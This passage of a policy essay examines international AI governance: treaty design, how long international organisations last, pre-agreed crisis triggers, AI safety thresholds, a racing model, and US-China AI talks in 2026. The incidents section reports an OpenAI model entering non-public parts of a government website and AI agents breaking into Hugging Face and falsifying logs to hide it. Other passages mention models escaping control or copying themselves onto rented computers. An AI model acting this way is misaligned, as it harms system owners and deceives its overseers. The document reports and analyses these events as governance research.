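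If no outside state could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, although Japan eventually used that treaty's terms to end it for all parties.

Scher and colleagues propose a much longer commitment, lasting until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. Their suggested conditions for lifting the limits include a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend), strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored development project. They say a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, and that leaders could end a long halt early if they judged it safe.

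If governments lost interest, the limits in Finke's scheme could lapse, because they end unless the parties agree to continue, and one reluctant power could block that agreement. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the limits would stay in place until governments decided that the conditions had been met. That protects better against complacency, but governments would have to give up far more control before they know how AI will develop. Even five years is long compared with Gan's baseline pause, which breaks down after 18.9 months.

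Leaving would not free a state from the draft's main restriction either, because parties could act against anyone trying to build superintelligence, including non-members. They would start with measures such as sanctions and, as a last resort, could use sabotage or military strikes. A state that expected to want to escape the restriction later might refuse to join or prepare in secret. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and propose building up to it in stages.

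### Whether compliance shows that a treaty works

Flexible terms may keep states in a treaty and complying with it, but this alone does not make the treaty a success. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that states may comply because they mostly sign treaties that require little beyond what they would have done anyway. They were answering scholars who had concluded from generally high compliance that treaties need little enforcement. They called the amount of change a treaty requires its depth. Deeper treaties usually create more temptation to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement.

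An example, again not from the paper, shows how perfect compliance can hide this. Suppose each of two states restrains its AI programme by an amount x. This lowers its own payoff by x² a year and raises the other's by 3x. A state that cheats avoids its own loss for a year, and if the other state finds out, both abandon restraint for the following year. The discount factor is 0.8. States will sign only a treaty that neither would gain by breaking.

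| Chance of discovering a breach | Most restraint the states can sustain (x) | Yearly gain to each state | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.33 | 2.22 | 100% |
| 50% | 0.86 | 1.84 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.62 | 100% |

Someone who looked only at compliance would think all three treaties worked equally well, and might conclude from the last one that monitoring is unnecessary.

Durability can also be a misleading measure of how much a treaty requires. Koremenos points out that the United States has ratified permanent human rights treaties so vague that they require little change in its behaviour. She thinks the coffee agreements, which lasted only a few years each, arguably required more of the country than the permanent convention against racial discrimination.

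AI declarations are an extreme case, because they require so little that governments can hardly break them. A better measure of any AI agreement would be what governments and companies did because of it, such as delaying a model, paying for tests they would have skipped or letting in an inspector. This is hard to establish because nobody can observe what they would have done without the agreement. For instance, national institutes have tested models jointly, but they might have done much of that work alone.

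Shallow agreements can still be useful despite this objection, because states sometimes build on them. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments mainly to research on the ozone layer and set no binding limits on emissions. Two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which did. Governments at the AI summits have not yet moved from studying risks to setting binding limits.

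## Organisations that outlast the threat they were built for

A treaty's review dates and adjustable limits are useful only if somebody collects the evidence for each review. A permanent organisation can do this when no threat is visible. It keeps test results and inspection records, staff who know how to produce them, agreed procedures, and contacts in other governments. If governments let it lapse, they have to replace all of these when the danger returns.

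*Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) gives two examples of organisations that proved useful again. Before the financial crisis of 2008, many people thought the International Monetary Fund had outlived its purpose. Its staff then helped turn it into a lender to wealthy economies as well as poor ones. The WHO's secretariat took the lead against SARS, although many other organisations were by then working on global health.

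Whether such a body is worth its cost depends on how likely a crisis is. Suppose an agency costs 1 a year. Without it, governments would spend 5 building a new one when a crisis came, and suffer 35 in harm in the meantime. If the chance of a crisis is 5 percent a year, the agency saves 2 a year on average, twice its cost. At 2 percent it saves only 0.8, and governments would do better to close it. But a skeleton staff that cost 0.25 and prevented half the loss would still be worth keeping, because it would save 0.4.

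### How long international organisations last

Debre and Dijkstra cite a count of 561 international organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, of which 218, or 39 percent, had ceased to exist by 2015. Those that died had lasted 23 years on average. Deaths peaked around the world wars and rose again with the end of the Cold War, from 5 percent of existing organisations in the 1980s to about 18 percent in the 1990s. In roughly a fifth of all the deaths, members stopped meeting without ever dissolving the organisation.

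Security organisations were the most likely to close without a successor, and technical and scientific ones were among the least likely to close. AI institutes do technical work on what is partly a security problem, so it is unclear which group they will resemble.

Debre and Dijkstra examined a sample of 150 organisations between 1815 and 2014 to find out what helps an organisation survive. By the end, 89 were still operating, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced by new organisations and 9 had become part of others. Staff size made the clearest difference. They estimate that, at any given age, an organisation with more than 50 permanent staff was about 77 percent less likely to die than one with a smaller staff over the whole period, and about 89 percent less likely in the years since 1945.

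These estimates may exaggerate the effect, partly because governments tend to give more staff to organisations they already value. Debre and Dijkstra also had exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of those without exact numbers had failed. They classed an organisation as small when historical sources gave no sign of a sizeable staff, so some forgotten organisations may have been larger than the data suggest.

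Flexible treaty terms, such as withdrawal clauses and amendment procedures, had no general effect on organisations' survival. Rosendorff and Milner's argument that escape clauses make agreements last longer may still hold, because an organisation can outlive many of the agreements it administers. Majority voting was a partial exception. Organisations that used it were more likely to die in their first years but less likely to die after about a decade.

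Researchers disagree about how much outside shocks contribute to the death of international organisations. *What Kills International Organizations?* treats them as a leading cause, whereas Debre and Dijkstra found no significant effect from wars between members or falling national incomes. Both could be right if shocks mostly kill small organisations. However, *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies 21 large ones that have died since 1815.

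Only four of the large organisations in Debre and Dijkstra's sample ceased to exist. Three, including the League of Nations, ended because of upheavals such as the Second World War and the end of the Cold War. The fourth, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, promoted the use of computers. It closed because its field was changing rapidly and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, was competing with it, and an AI body could face both problems.

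### Surviving without being useful

An organisation can continue to operate while accomplishing very little. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 economic organisations that had promised free trade among their members. For each year, she checked whether an organisation had met and whether its members traded with each other at least as much as a standard model predicted from the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a shared language. By this test, about 52 percent were alive and 10 percent were dead. The other 38 percent were "zombies", which continued to operate but whose members traded less than the model predicted.

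Trade is a rough measure of an organisation's usefulness because many other things affect trade. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little in trade but became an important peacekeeper. An organisation may also be inactive because nobody needs it yet. Gray mentions the Caribbean's Regional Security System, founded in 1982, which has done relatively little since the invasion of Grenada the following year. Counting meetings cannot show whether such a body would work in an emergency.

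Gray found that organisations were more likely to be alive if their officials could make decisions independently and their headquarters were in a city where people wanted to work. She measured a city's appeal by the extra pay the US State Department gives diplomats posted there. The Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM is based in Georgetown, Guyana. A report it commissioned found that it had once attracted the region's best candidates but now struggled to fill senior posts, partly because living conditions in the city had worsened. AI institutes have a different recruitment problem because they compete with AI companies for researchers.

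Officials have their own reasons to keep an organisation going. Debre and Dijkstra cite the political economist Susan Strange, who thought international officials would fight for their generous pensions. A government therefore needs evidence beyond the organisation's own account that it is still useful. In a later policy brief, Gray proposes comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its past record, to distinguish stagnation from decline or a change of purpose. For an AI institute, the record could include how many new models it tested before release and how often a developer changed something as a result.

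### NATO without the Soviet Union

The United States, Canada and ten European countries founded NATO in 1949, mainly to deter a Soviet attack. In 1991 the Soviet Union collapsed and the rival alliance it had led, the Warsaw Pact, dissolved, but NATO survived. In *Institutional Assets and Adaptability* (2000), the political scientist Celeste Wallander explained this by distinguishing assets (rules, procedures and working practices) that suit only one kind of problem from those that are useful for many. An alliance whose assets only help it face an outside enemy will probably disappear with that enemy.

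NATO abandoned its plans for stopping a Soviet invasion of West Germany, which were of little use after 1991. American forces in Europe fell from more than 300,000 to about 100,000 by the mid-1990s. But the alliance also had a joint military command, common technical standards and long practice in settling disputes among its members, which were useful for other purposes. It used these in 1995 to lead about 60,000 troops into Bosnia to enforce a peace agreement, and it trained with former opponents through the Partnership for Peace programme.

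Wallander's theory does not rule out other explanations. The United States wanted to keep its influence in Europe, and countries that had been under Soviet control wanted protection from Russia. Debre and Dijkstra add that members hesitated to give up such an extensive institution when the future was uncertain.

When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NATO still had a headquarters and a command structure through which its members could respond, but only three of them were meeting its guideline of spending 2 percent of national income on defence. NATO had closed its Atlantic command in 2003 and decided to create a new one in 2018. It did not approve detailed new plans for defending each region until 2023. Its general assets had kept it alive through the quiet period, but the specific ones it was founded to provide had to be rebuilt over many years.

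An AI institute could make the same mistake. A test of whether today's models can help make a particular pathogen may be obsolete in two years, but legal access to companies' models and staff who can design new tests will remain useful. These general assets would help the institute find other work if governments lost interest in catastrophic risk, but they would not by themselves keep its biological tests up to date.

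### The Nuclear Security Summits

Between 2010 and 2016, leaders held four summits to try to prevent nuclear terrorism, with no permanent organisation to support them. There had never been a nuclear terrorist attack. Barack Obama invited 46 other countries to the first summit, in Washington, and asked them to help secure the highly enriched uranium and plutonium that terrorists might use in a bomb. Leaders were expected to bring national pledges, which diplomats called "house gifts", and to report on those pledges at the next summit.

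The arrangement produced results that people could check. By the White House's count, participants made more than 260 national commitments at the first three summits and had carried out nearly three-quarters of them by 2016. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that grades countries' nuclear security, found that the number of countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material fell from 32 in 2012 to 24 in 2016. The summits also pushed governments to ratify a stronger convention on protecting nuclear material, which took effect five weeks after the last summit.

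Russia did not attend the final summit. The remaining leaders passed the work on to the UN, the International Atomic Energy Agency, Interpol and two voluntary partnerships, and a group of officials agreed to keep meeting. One of the partnerships, which the United States and Russia led together, stopped meeting after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

Progress slowed once the summits ended. The number of countries with weapons-usable material fell to 22 by 2018 and was still 22 in 2023. NTI's 2020 index reported that improvement in nuclear security had slowed, and its 2023 index found that conditions were getting worse in many countries. The end of the summits may not be the main reason, since governments had probably removed the easiest material first, and relations with Russia had deteriorated since 2014.

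The nuclear security summits were best suited to tasks that governments could finish. Once a country has shipped out its last highly enriched uranium, it does not need another summit to keep the material out, but guards, inspections and training have to continue every year. Most AI safety work is also ongoing, because each new model needs new tests. Leaders' meetings can prompt governments to start an institute or publish a framework, but others have to do the work between meetings.

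### AI bodies with a recurring task

Several AI bodies now have recurring work, whether or not there has been an incident. They differ in who does the work and how easily a government could stop it.

| Body | Who does the work | Recurring task | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| British and American AI institutes | Government employees | Testing new models | One government can cut or redirect each of them |
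| International network of institutes | Members' own staff, with Britain coordinating | Comparing and improving test methods | Has no separate staff to continue if members lose interest |
| EU AI Office | European Commission staff | Enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | Has no authority over models kept out of the EU |
| International AI Safety Report | Outside experts, with a secretariat in Britain | Reviewing the evidence on risks | Depends on its host's support |
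| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts, with support from UN staff | Publishing a yearly report | Cannot prescribe policy or cover military AI |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments and other participants | Meeting once a year | Cannot bind anyone |

The EU AI Office looks the most secure because it has legal duties that continue when no threat is visible, and it belongs to the largest organisation in Debre and Dijkstra's sample, with about 43,000 staff. The network of institutes is more vulnerable, although its members can keep testing on their own if the network lapses.

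The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025, are modest compared with the agencies some researchers had proposed. Chesterman (2026), who had been the principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, recalls in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that governments discussing the subject at a 2024 UN summit had no interest in anything ambitious and little money for it.

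In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The members serve in a personal capacity. Their first report was due at the first Dialogue, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026. A second Dialogue was scheduled for New York in 2027. This timetable gives governments a reason to return to the subject every year, but it doesn't require them to act on the report.

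The UN's work could continue despite American opposition. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that an organisation is more likely to die when a larger share of its members leave, but more likely to survive when the state that leaves is dominant in its region. Many such states later return, often after reforms. The panel could probably survive without American support, but it would be less useful if American companies and officials did not share what they knew about the most capable models.

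Chesterman argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency followed the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He acknowledges that governments acted quickly on the ozone layer without such a disaster. Change can also be slow even after a crisis, as the atomic agency was founded 12 years after the bombs fell. If he is broadly right, small AI bodies are unlikely to gain much authority in a quiet period, but they can keep the expertise that a stronger organisation would need.

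### Safety work that rivals can share

A permanent body that includes rivals needs work that neither side considers a security threat. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) assesses whether cooperation in each of four research areas could make AI in general more capable, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give someone an opportunity to do harm.

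| Area | What rivals could share fairly safely | What could be dangerous to share |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Ways to confirm claims about a model or its use of computing power | Details of chips and data-centre security |
| Protocols and best practices | Standards based on knowledge that both sides already have | Detailed practices related to national security |
| Infrastructure | Software for running tests | Computing power that a rival could use for harmful projects |
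| Evaluations | Tests for false or biased content, and research on how to make tests reliable | Tests for cyberattacks or weapons, and techniques that bring out a model's full abilities |

Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and protocols to be the easier areas for cooperation. Verification often means confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power a training run used, so the research need not improve anyone's models. A rival could still hide a backdoor in a jointly developed tool and use it to fake compliance. The paper suggests developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws.

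Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. One useful protocol would be a common definition of an AI incident, which could also clarify what the US and China should report through their new channel. The main danger is political, because governments and companies often try to write international standards that favour their own interests.

These are informal judgments about broad areas, and Bucknall and colleagues did not compare the benefits of working on each. That omission matters because some topics may be safe to share partly because little depends on them. For example, rivals could easily compare tests for biased content but would learn little about each other's most dangerous models. They would learn far more from tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons, but those are among the hardest to share.

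This problem affects verification less because verification is relatively safe to study together and potentially very valuable. For example, cheaper monitoring would let a pause like the one in Gan's model last much longer. Governments are also more likely to trust a tool that their own engineers helped design. Joint research could therefore make a future agreement easier to reach, even if neither government wants one yet.

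Countries have cooperated during periods of much greater hostility. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs in the early 1960s for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. The two countries later worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests.

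Researchers can sometimes keep working together when their governments are barely talking. China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, ahead of Britain, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-authors. Academics can start a project without a summit, but they need visas, funding and permission to share their work, all of which a government can withdraw. They also usually have no access to secret models or military data centres. Their work can produce better verification tools, but governments would still have to let inspectors use them.

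## Responses agreed in advance for when a threat returns

A permanent organisation can collect evidence throughout a quiet period, but governments also need to agree on what evidence would make them act. A trigger is a condition, agreed in advance, that activates a duty or a response. Negotiators have to settle who does the measuring, what value activates the trigger, what then happens automatically and what officials still have to decide. Under the International Health Regulations, for example, a country that finds one case of smallpox must notify the WHO. The country's own doctors do the measuring, one case is enough and notification is automatic, but governments still have to decide what to do about vaccines and travel.

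### False alarms and late alarms

A trigger can go off when there is no danger, or it can go off too late. Suppose an AI institute tests 100 models, ten of which are dangerous. If it sets a low alarm level, it catches nine of the ten but also stops 30 of the 90 safe models. If it sets a high level, it stops only three safe models but misses five dangerous ones until they have done harm. The low level is better if missing a dangerous model does more than about seven times as much harm as stopping a safe one. Moving the level reduces one kind of error and increases the other, and only a better test can reduce both.

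After some quiet years, officials may believe that only two models in 100 are dangerous. A low trigger level then seems worthwhile only if missing a dangerous model is about 37 times as bad as a false alarm, so companies and ministries will press for a higher one. If the agreement fixes the level and requires a vote to change it, officials cannot raise it unnoticed.

Governments can also assign responses that take little effort to low alert levels and more demanding ones to high levels. A false alarm does little harm if it only leads to a meeting.

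### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The International Asteroid Warning Network is a group of observatories and modellers set up on the UN's recommendation. It warns governments, through the UN, whenever an asteroid wider than about 10 metres has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting Earth. A separate group of space agencies, the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, then considers whether to send a spacecraft.

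IAWN first used this trigger in January 2025, for asteroid 2024 YR4, which a telescope in Chile had found a month earlier. According to IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), the asteroid was probably 40 to 90 metres wide and could cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres from where it hit.

| Date in 2025 | Estimated chance of impact in 2032 | Response |
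|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 1.2% | The estimate passes the 1 percent threshold |
| 29 January | 1.3% | IAWN issues its first formal warning |
| 31 January | Above 1% | The mission planners decide it is too early to act |
| 18 February | 3.1% (the peak) | Observations continue |
| 21 February | Below 1% | IAWN keeps observing to confirm the drop |
| 24 February | 0.004% | IAWN gives the all-clear |

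Three centres in the United States and Europe calculated the probability and compared their results before the warning went out. According to the minutes of IAWN's *20th Steering Committee Meeting* (2025), the comparison helped them find the sources of any differences, and using several telescopes guarded against errors at any one of them.

The estimated chance of impact rose and then fell because astronomers were narrowing down the asteroid's path. As a simplified example, suppose the asteroid could cross anywhere along a line a million kilometres long. Earth is nearly 13,000 kilometres wide, so it covers about 1.3 percent of the line. If new observations shorten the line to 410,000 kilometres and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1 percent. Once the line no longer includes Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing. According to *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024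 YR4* (2026), a full moon prevented new observations from 9 to 15 February, and observations later that month ruled out the impact.

If the estimates are accurate, only one in 100 asteroids that set off the 1 percent trigger will hit. About ten of the 100 would go on to reach 10 percent, the level at which IAWN had agreed to notify governments again so that they could plan preparations on the ground. Waiting for 10 percent would therefore reduce false alarms from 99 to about nine for each real impact.

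But waiting could shorten preparation by years. Astronomers could see 2024 YR4 until April 2025, and then not again until June 2028. If the estimate had been 9 percent that April, a 10 percent trigger could not have gone off until June 2028, four and a half years before the possible impact. IAWN also planned to report in April if the estimate was still above 1 percent, and ESA, the European Space Agency, expected the mission planners to then make recommendations to the UN. False alarms at 1 percent are tolerable partly because they are rare. One of the network's scientists told the meeting that an asteroid of this size reaches that level about once in 50 years.

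A trigger also covers only the danger its drafters had in mind. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) ruled out a significant risk to Earth from asteroid 2024 YR4, but astronomers needed later observations to rule out a collision with the Moon, as *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) reports.

The system worked well, but governments didn't have to do anything expensive, and none of them could gain an advantage by hiding the asteroid. The episode is good evidence that states can agree on how to measure a danger and when to announce it, but it provides little evidence about whether they would pay for a response.

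### Currency swap lines

Central banks have prepared a costlier response without setting a numerical trigger. Many commercial banks outside the United States borrow in dollars, which their own central banks cannot create. In a panic, these commercial banks may be unable to renew their loans. Under a swap line, the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, gives another central bank dollars in exchange for that country's currency, and the two central banks later reverse the exchange at the same rate. The other central bank lends the dollars to its commercial banks and bears the loss if they fail to repay.

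| Date | What the Federal Reserve did | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| December 2007 | Opened lines with the European Central Bank and the Swiss National Bank | $20 billion and $4 billion |
| October 2008 | Removed the limits for the euro area, Britain, Switzerland and Japan | Total use peaked at more than $580 billion in December |
| February 2010 | Let the lines expire | None |
| May 2010 | Reopened lines with those four and Canada | $30 billion for Canada, no fixed limit for the others |
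| October 2013 | Made the lines among the six central banks permanent | No end date |
| March 2020 | Made borrowing cheaper, then added nine temporary lines | $60 billion each for six central banks, $30 billion each for three |

The Federal Reserve's dollar swap lines expired on 1 February 2010, when the crisis seemed to be over. Just over three months later, the Greek debt crisis made dollars scarce again and the Federal Reserve had to reopen them. Making the lines permanent removed the need to renegotiate them and the risk that a fixed term would end just before a danger returned.

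When COVID-19 caused a rush for dollars in 2020, the six central banks announced easier terms on 15 March. Four days later, the Federal Reserve reopened lines with the other nine central banks that had them in 2008. The earlier network had taken about ten months to reach that size. Total borrowing reached nearly $450 billion in late May. Preparation was probably not the only reason for the speed, since the 2020 panic was more sudden and officials remembered 2008.

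The Federal Reserve's permanent swap lines had the price, legal terms and procedures settled in advance, so officials only had to decide when to use them and whom to add. This is useful when nobody can define a crisis precisely beforehand. However, the Federal Reserve could expect to get its dollars back with interest, and a foreign banking collapse would also have hurt the United States. The Federal Reserve has never opened such a line with China's central bank. Rivals who agreed to pause AI development would be giving up something much harder to recover than dollars.

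### Why AI has no equivalent of an impact probability

An asteroid's orbit follows known physics, and observatories in many countries can measure it. The harm an AI model could do depends on who uses it, what safeguards it has and how well potential victims can defend themselves. The developer also holds much of the evidence.

AI companies don't measure the same thing when they set safety thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared their thresholds for cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" level depends on what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much additional harm the model is likely to cause. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's policy no longer had a cyber category.

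Anterola and colleagues propose a common measure for cyberattacks: the number of attempts per year multiplied by the chance of success and the damage from each success. A model would be scored by how much it increases this total. But estimates of current cybercrime damage range from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and the paper's other inputs are mostly illustrative guesses. Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons.

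Companies also differ in how often they test and how large a buffer they leave between the alarm level and the level they consider dangerous, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A larger buffer gives an earlier warning but causes more false alarms.

Governments could instead wait for an incident, which is easier to recognise. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applied a set of proposed criteria to ten cases. Five met the criteria for an international response, two for an alert and three for neither. The paper also found that the incident rules in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, mostly require confirmed harm. In California, for example, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The company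 may never learn what the thief did with the weights, so governments could be alerted late or not at all. Gomez and colleagues would escalate a theft of weights immediately, as the International Health Regulations do with smallpox.

Some harms are always present, so a trigger based on their presence alone would never switch off. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, some 500,000 people, show signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues suggest that officials respond to an unusual change in such a rate, as banks do with fraud losses. Governments would first have to agree on how to count the cases.

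### A conditional treaty and a plan for crises

The conditional AI safety treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed in 2025 avoids the need for a common measure by using two triggers. The first is the amount of computing power above which a model needs an audit. Government institutes would examine the model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings, and other auditors would check the developer's security and risk management.

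The proposal lets the institutes set the threshold. Thresholds in other proposals it reviews range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of 10,000. Computing power is a crude guide to danger, but a false alarm at this stage leads only to an audit.

The second trigger is the institutes' judgement. If they decide that a model poses an unacceptable risk, governments must make sure its development pauses. The proposal also says the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose such a risk. These two standards conflict when the tests are inconclusive, as they often are. An inconclusive result stops the model if developers must prove safety, which will cause more false alarms, but lets it continue if institutes must prove danger, so the alarm may come late. Negotiators would have to choose between the standards and decide what happens when the American and Chinese institutes disagree.

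More convincing tests could help. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's idea of a randomised trial to find out whether an AI model helps non-experts make a biological weapon. A clear result would be hard to dismiss, but the developer might have trained a stronger model by the time the trial ended.

Mengesha and colleagues start by asking what a government would need to be able to do in response to many possible crises, whatever their likelihood. For example, officials can work out today who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers, which agency would take charge, and what legal powers it would need to shut the model down.

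The paper collects scenarios of four kinds: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each scenario, it assesses whether each government capability would help, whether officials could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. In a pilot covering 13 of 65 capabilities, officials would usually have needed to prepare all but one in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13, so one missing capability could make the whole response fail.

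Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under most of the strategies the paper considers. If that result holds, governments could prepare both capabilities before agreeing on how likely a disaster is, much as central banks settled the terms of their swap lines without predicting the next panic. But the researchers rated the capabilities themselves, with at most two ratings for each, and they say the ranking is tentative.

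The paper deliberately omits triggers. It would therefore complement the conditional treaty, which specifies when developers must stop but covers in much less detail what governments should do if a dangerous model is already loose.

### Whether a warning disaster would slow a race

Many people expect a limited AI disaster to frighten governments into cooperating. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not, unless it changed what states gain by racing. In his model, two states compete to deploy AGI, an AI that could do any intellectual task better than people. Let V be its value, π the chance that it is safe, D the loss to each state in a catastrophe, I the cost of deploying it and f the follower's share of the benefits. The payoffs are:

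- Deploying first = (1 − f)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Following = fπV − (1 − π)D

Both states suffer the same catastrophe, so D cancels out when a state compares its two options. Deploying first is better by (1 − 2f)πV − I.

Suppose V is 100, π is 60 percent, D is 200, I is 10 and the follower gets nothing. Deploying first is worth −30 and following is worth −80, so the state deploys even though it expects to lose. Tan calls the range of cases in which this happens the "suicide region". If a warning disaster convinces both states that D is 400, the payoffs fall to −110 and −160, but deploying first is still better by 50.

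The winner-takes-all assumption maximizes the advantage of deploying first. If the follower received 20 percent of the benefits, the advantage would fall from 50 to 26, and at about 42 percent it would disappear. Tan expects the follower's share to be close to zero because he thinks the winner would dominate every field, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt. But D cancels out regardless of the follower's share, so rejecting this assumption does not by itself answer his argument.

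The cancellation depends on a different assumption, that the rival will deploy a system just as dangerous if the first state waits. Suppose instead that both get 0 if neither deploys. In the example, waiting is then better if the state thinks its rival is more than 62.5 percent likely to wait too. If D rises to 400, that threshold falls to about 31 percent. A warning disaster could therefore help a great deal if each state had some reason to expect the other to wait. Tan replies that the race is already under way and each side must assume that its rival will continue. But he also cites a model from RAND, an American research organisation, in which mutual restraint is stable before a race begins if a catastrophe would do enough harm.

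Governments might also learn from a disaster that AGI is harder to control than they had thought. That would lower π, which does not cancel out. In the example, deploying first stops being worthwhile once π falls below 10 percent. But a disaster could also speed up the race if each state believed its own system was safer than its rival's. If a state thinks its system is 60 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 50 percent, a D of 200 adds 20 to the advantage of deploying first, and a D of 400 adds 40.

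Tan accepts that a disaster could slow the race if it led governments to change the payoffs. He suggests making states share the benefits of safe AGI, or making a developer forfeit a large deposit if it deploys a system without an independent safety certificate. In the example, losing more than 50 for certain would deter a state from deploying first. He admits that nobody could post a deposit large enough to cover a global catastrophe, and it is hard to imagine who could confiscate one from a superpower.

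A response agreed in advance could instead give each state more reason to expect the other to wait. For example, the United States and China could agree to pause their largest training runs automatically for 60 days if model weights were stolen or an AI system escaped its developer's control. They could use their new incident channel to confirm what had happened, while inspectors checked that the chips were idle. Extending the pause would require a new decision. A false alarm would delay both sides by two months, and a government that refused to stop would reveal its intentions within days. Joint tests would also give each side less reason to assume that its own system was safer.

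Such a pause would need monitoring that was already working when the incident occurred. Tan warns that monitoring can set off a last-minute race, because a state that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system. He therefore recommends combining monitoring with an agreement to share the benefits, which the two governments would have to negotiate before either knew who would win.

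## What governments rebuilt after the AI incidents of 2026

The United States and China had no agreed response of this kind when AI systems began breaking into real computers in 2026. In June, a model that OpenAI was training and evaluating internally entered non-public parts of an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed records tied to individual patients, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reports that the agents tried to hide the break-in by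 falsifying logs.

The main diplomatic response was talks between Washington and Beijing. By 21 November 2026 the two governments had announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The American side also said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither government had said publicly which incidents it must report, and neither had promised to restrain its companies.

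### The alarm before the incidents

The talks predated both incidents. On 11 May 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* reported that officials were exploring an emergency channel for AI. The officials said that Mythos, a new Anthropic model, had alarmed both governments. Anthropic had withheld it from general release because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. Evidence of a model's capabilities may therefore be enough to end a quiet period, at least when the danger is cyberattack, which governments already understand well.

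Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had already authorised talks on AI in 2023, and these took place in Geneva in May 2024. Americans who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation dismissed their concerns about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to American export controls. That November the two presidents agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, advised the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but said they did not seem particularly interested. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had then gone more than two years without official talks.

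Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume talks on AI between their governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol for keeping the most powerful models away from criminals and other non-state groups (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington had issued no matching statement when the Asia Society, an American policy organisation, published *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

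The June and July incidents came between this agreement and the first talks. They probably made an incident channel seem more urgent, but officials were already discussing one in May. Trade gave both governments another reason to talk. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says China had treated the earlier AI dialogue partly as a way to stabilise relations, much as it had used climate talks. A dialogue that also serves to stabilise relations might continue after the fear of AI fades, but a trade dispute could end it while the danger is still growing.

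### The September agreement

Bessent and the American trade representative Jamieson Greer met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September for the first AI talks. *AS dan Tiongkok Siapkan Jalur Peringatan AI untuk Cegah Krisis* (2026), an Indonesian news report, says the proposals included a way for the two sides to notify each other of serious AI incidents. China's Commerce Ministry described the talks as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

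Trump and Xi approved the dialogue and the incident channel on 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. Each government published its own account. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American account, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one in full.

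| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
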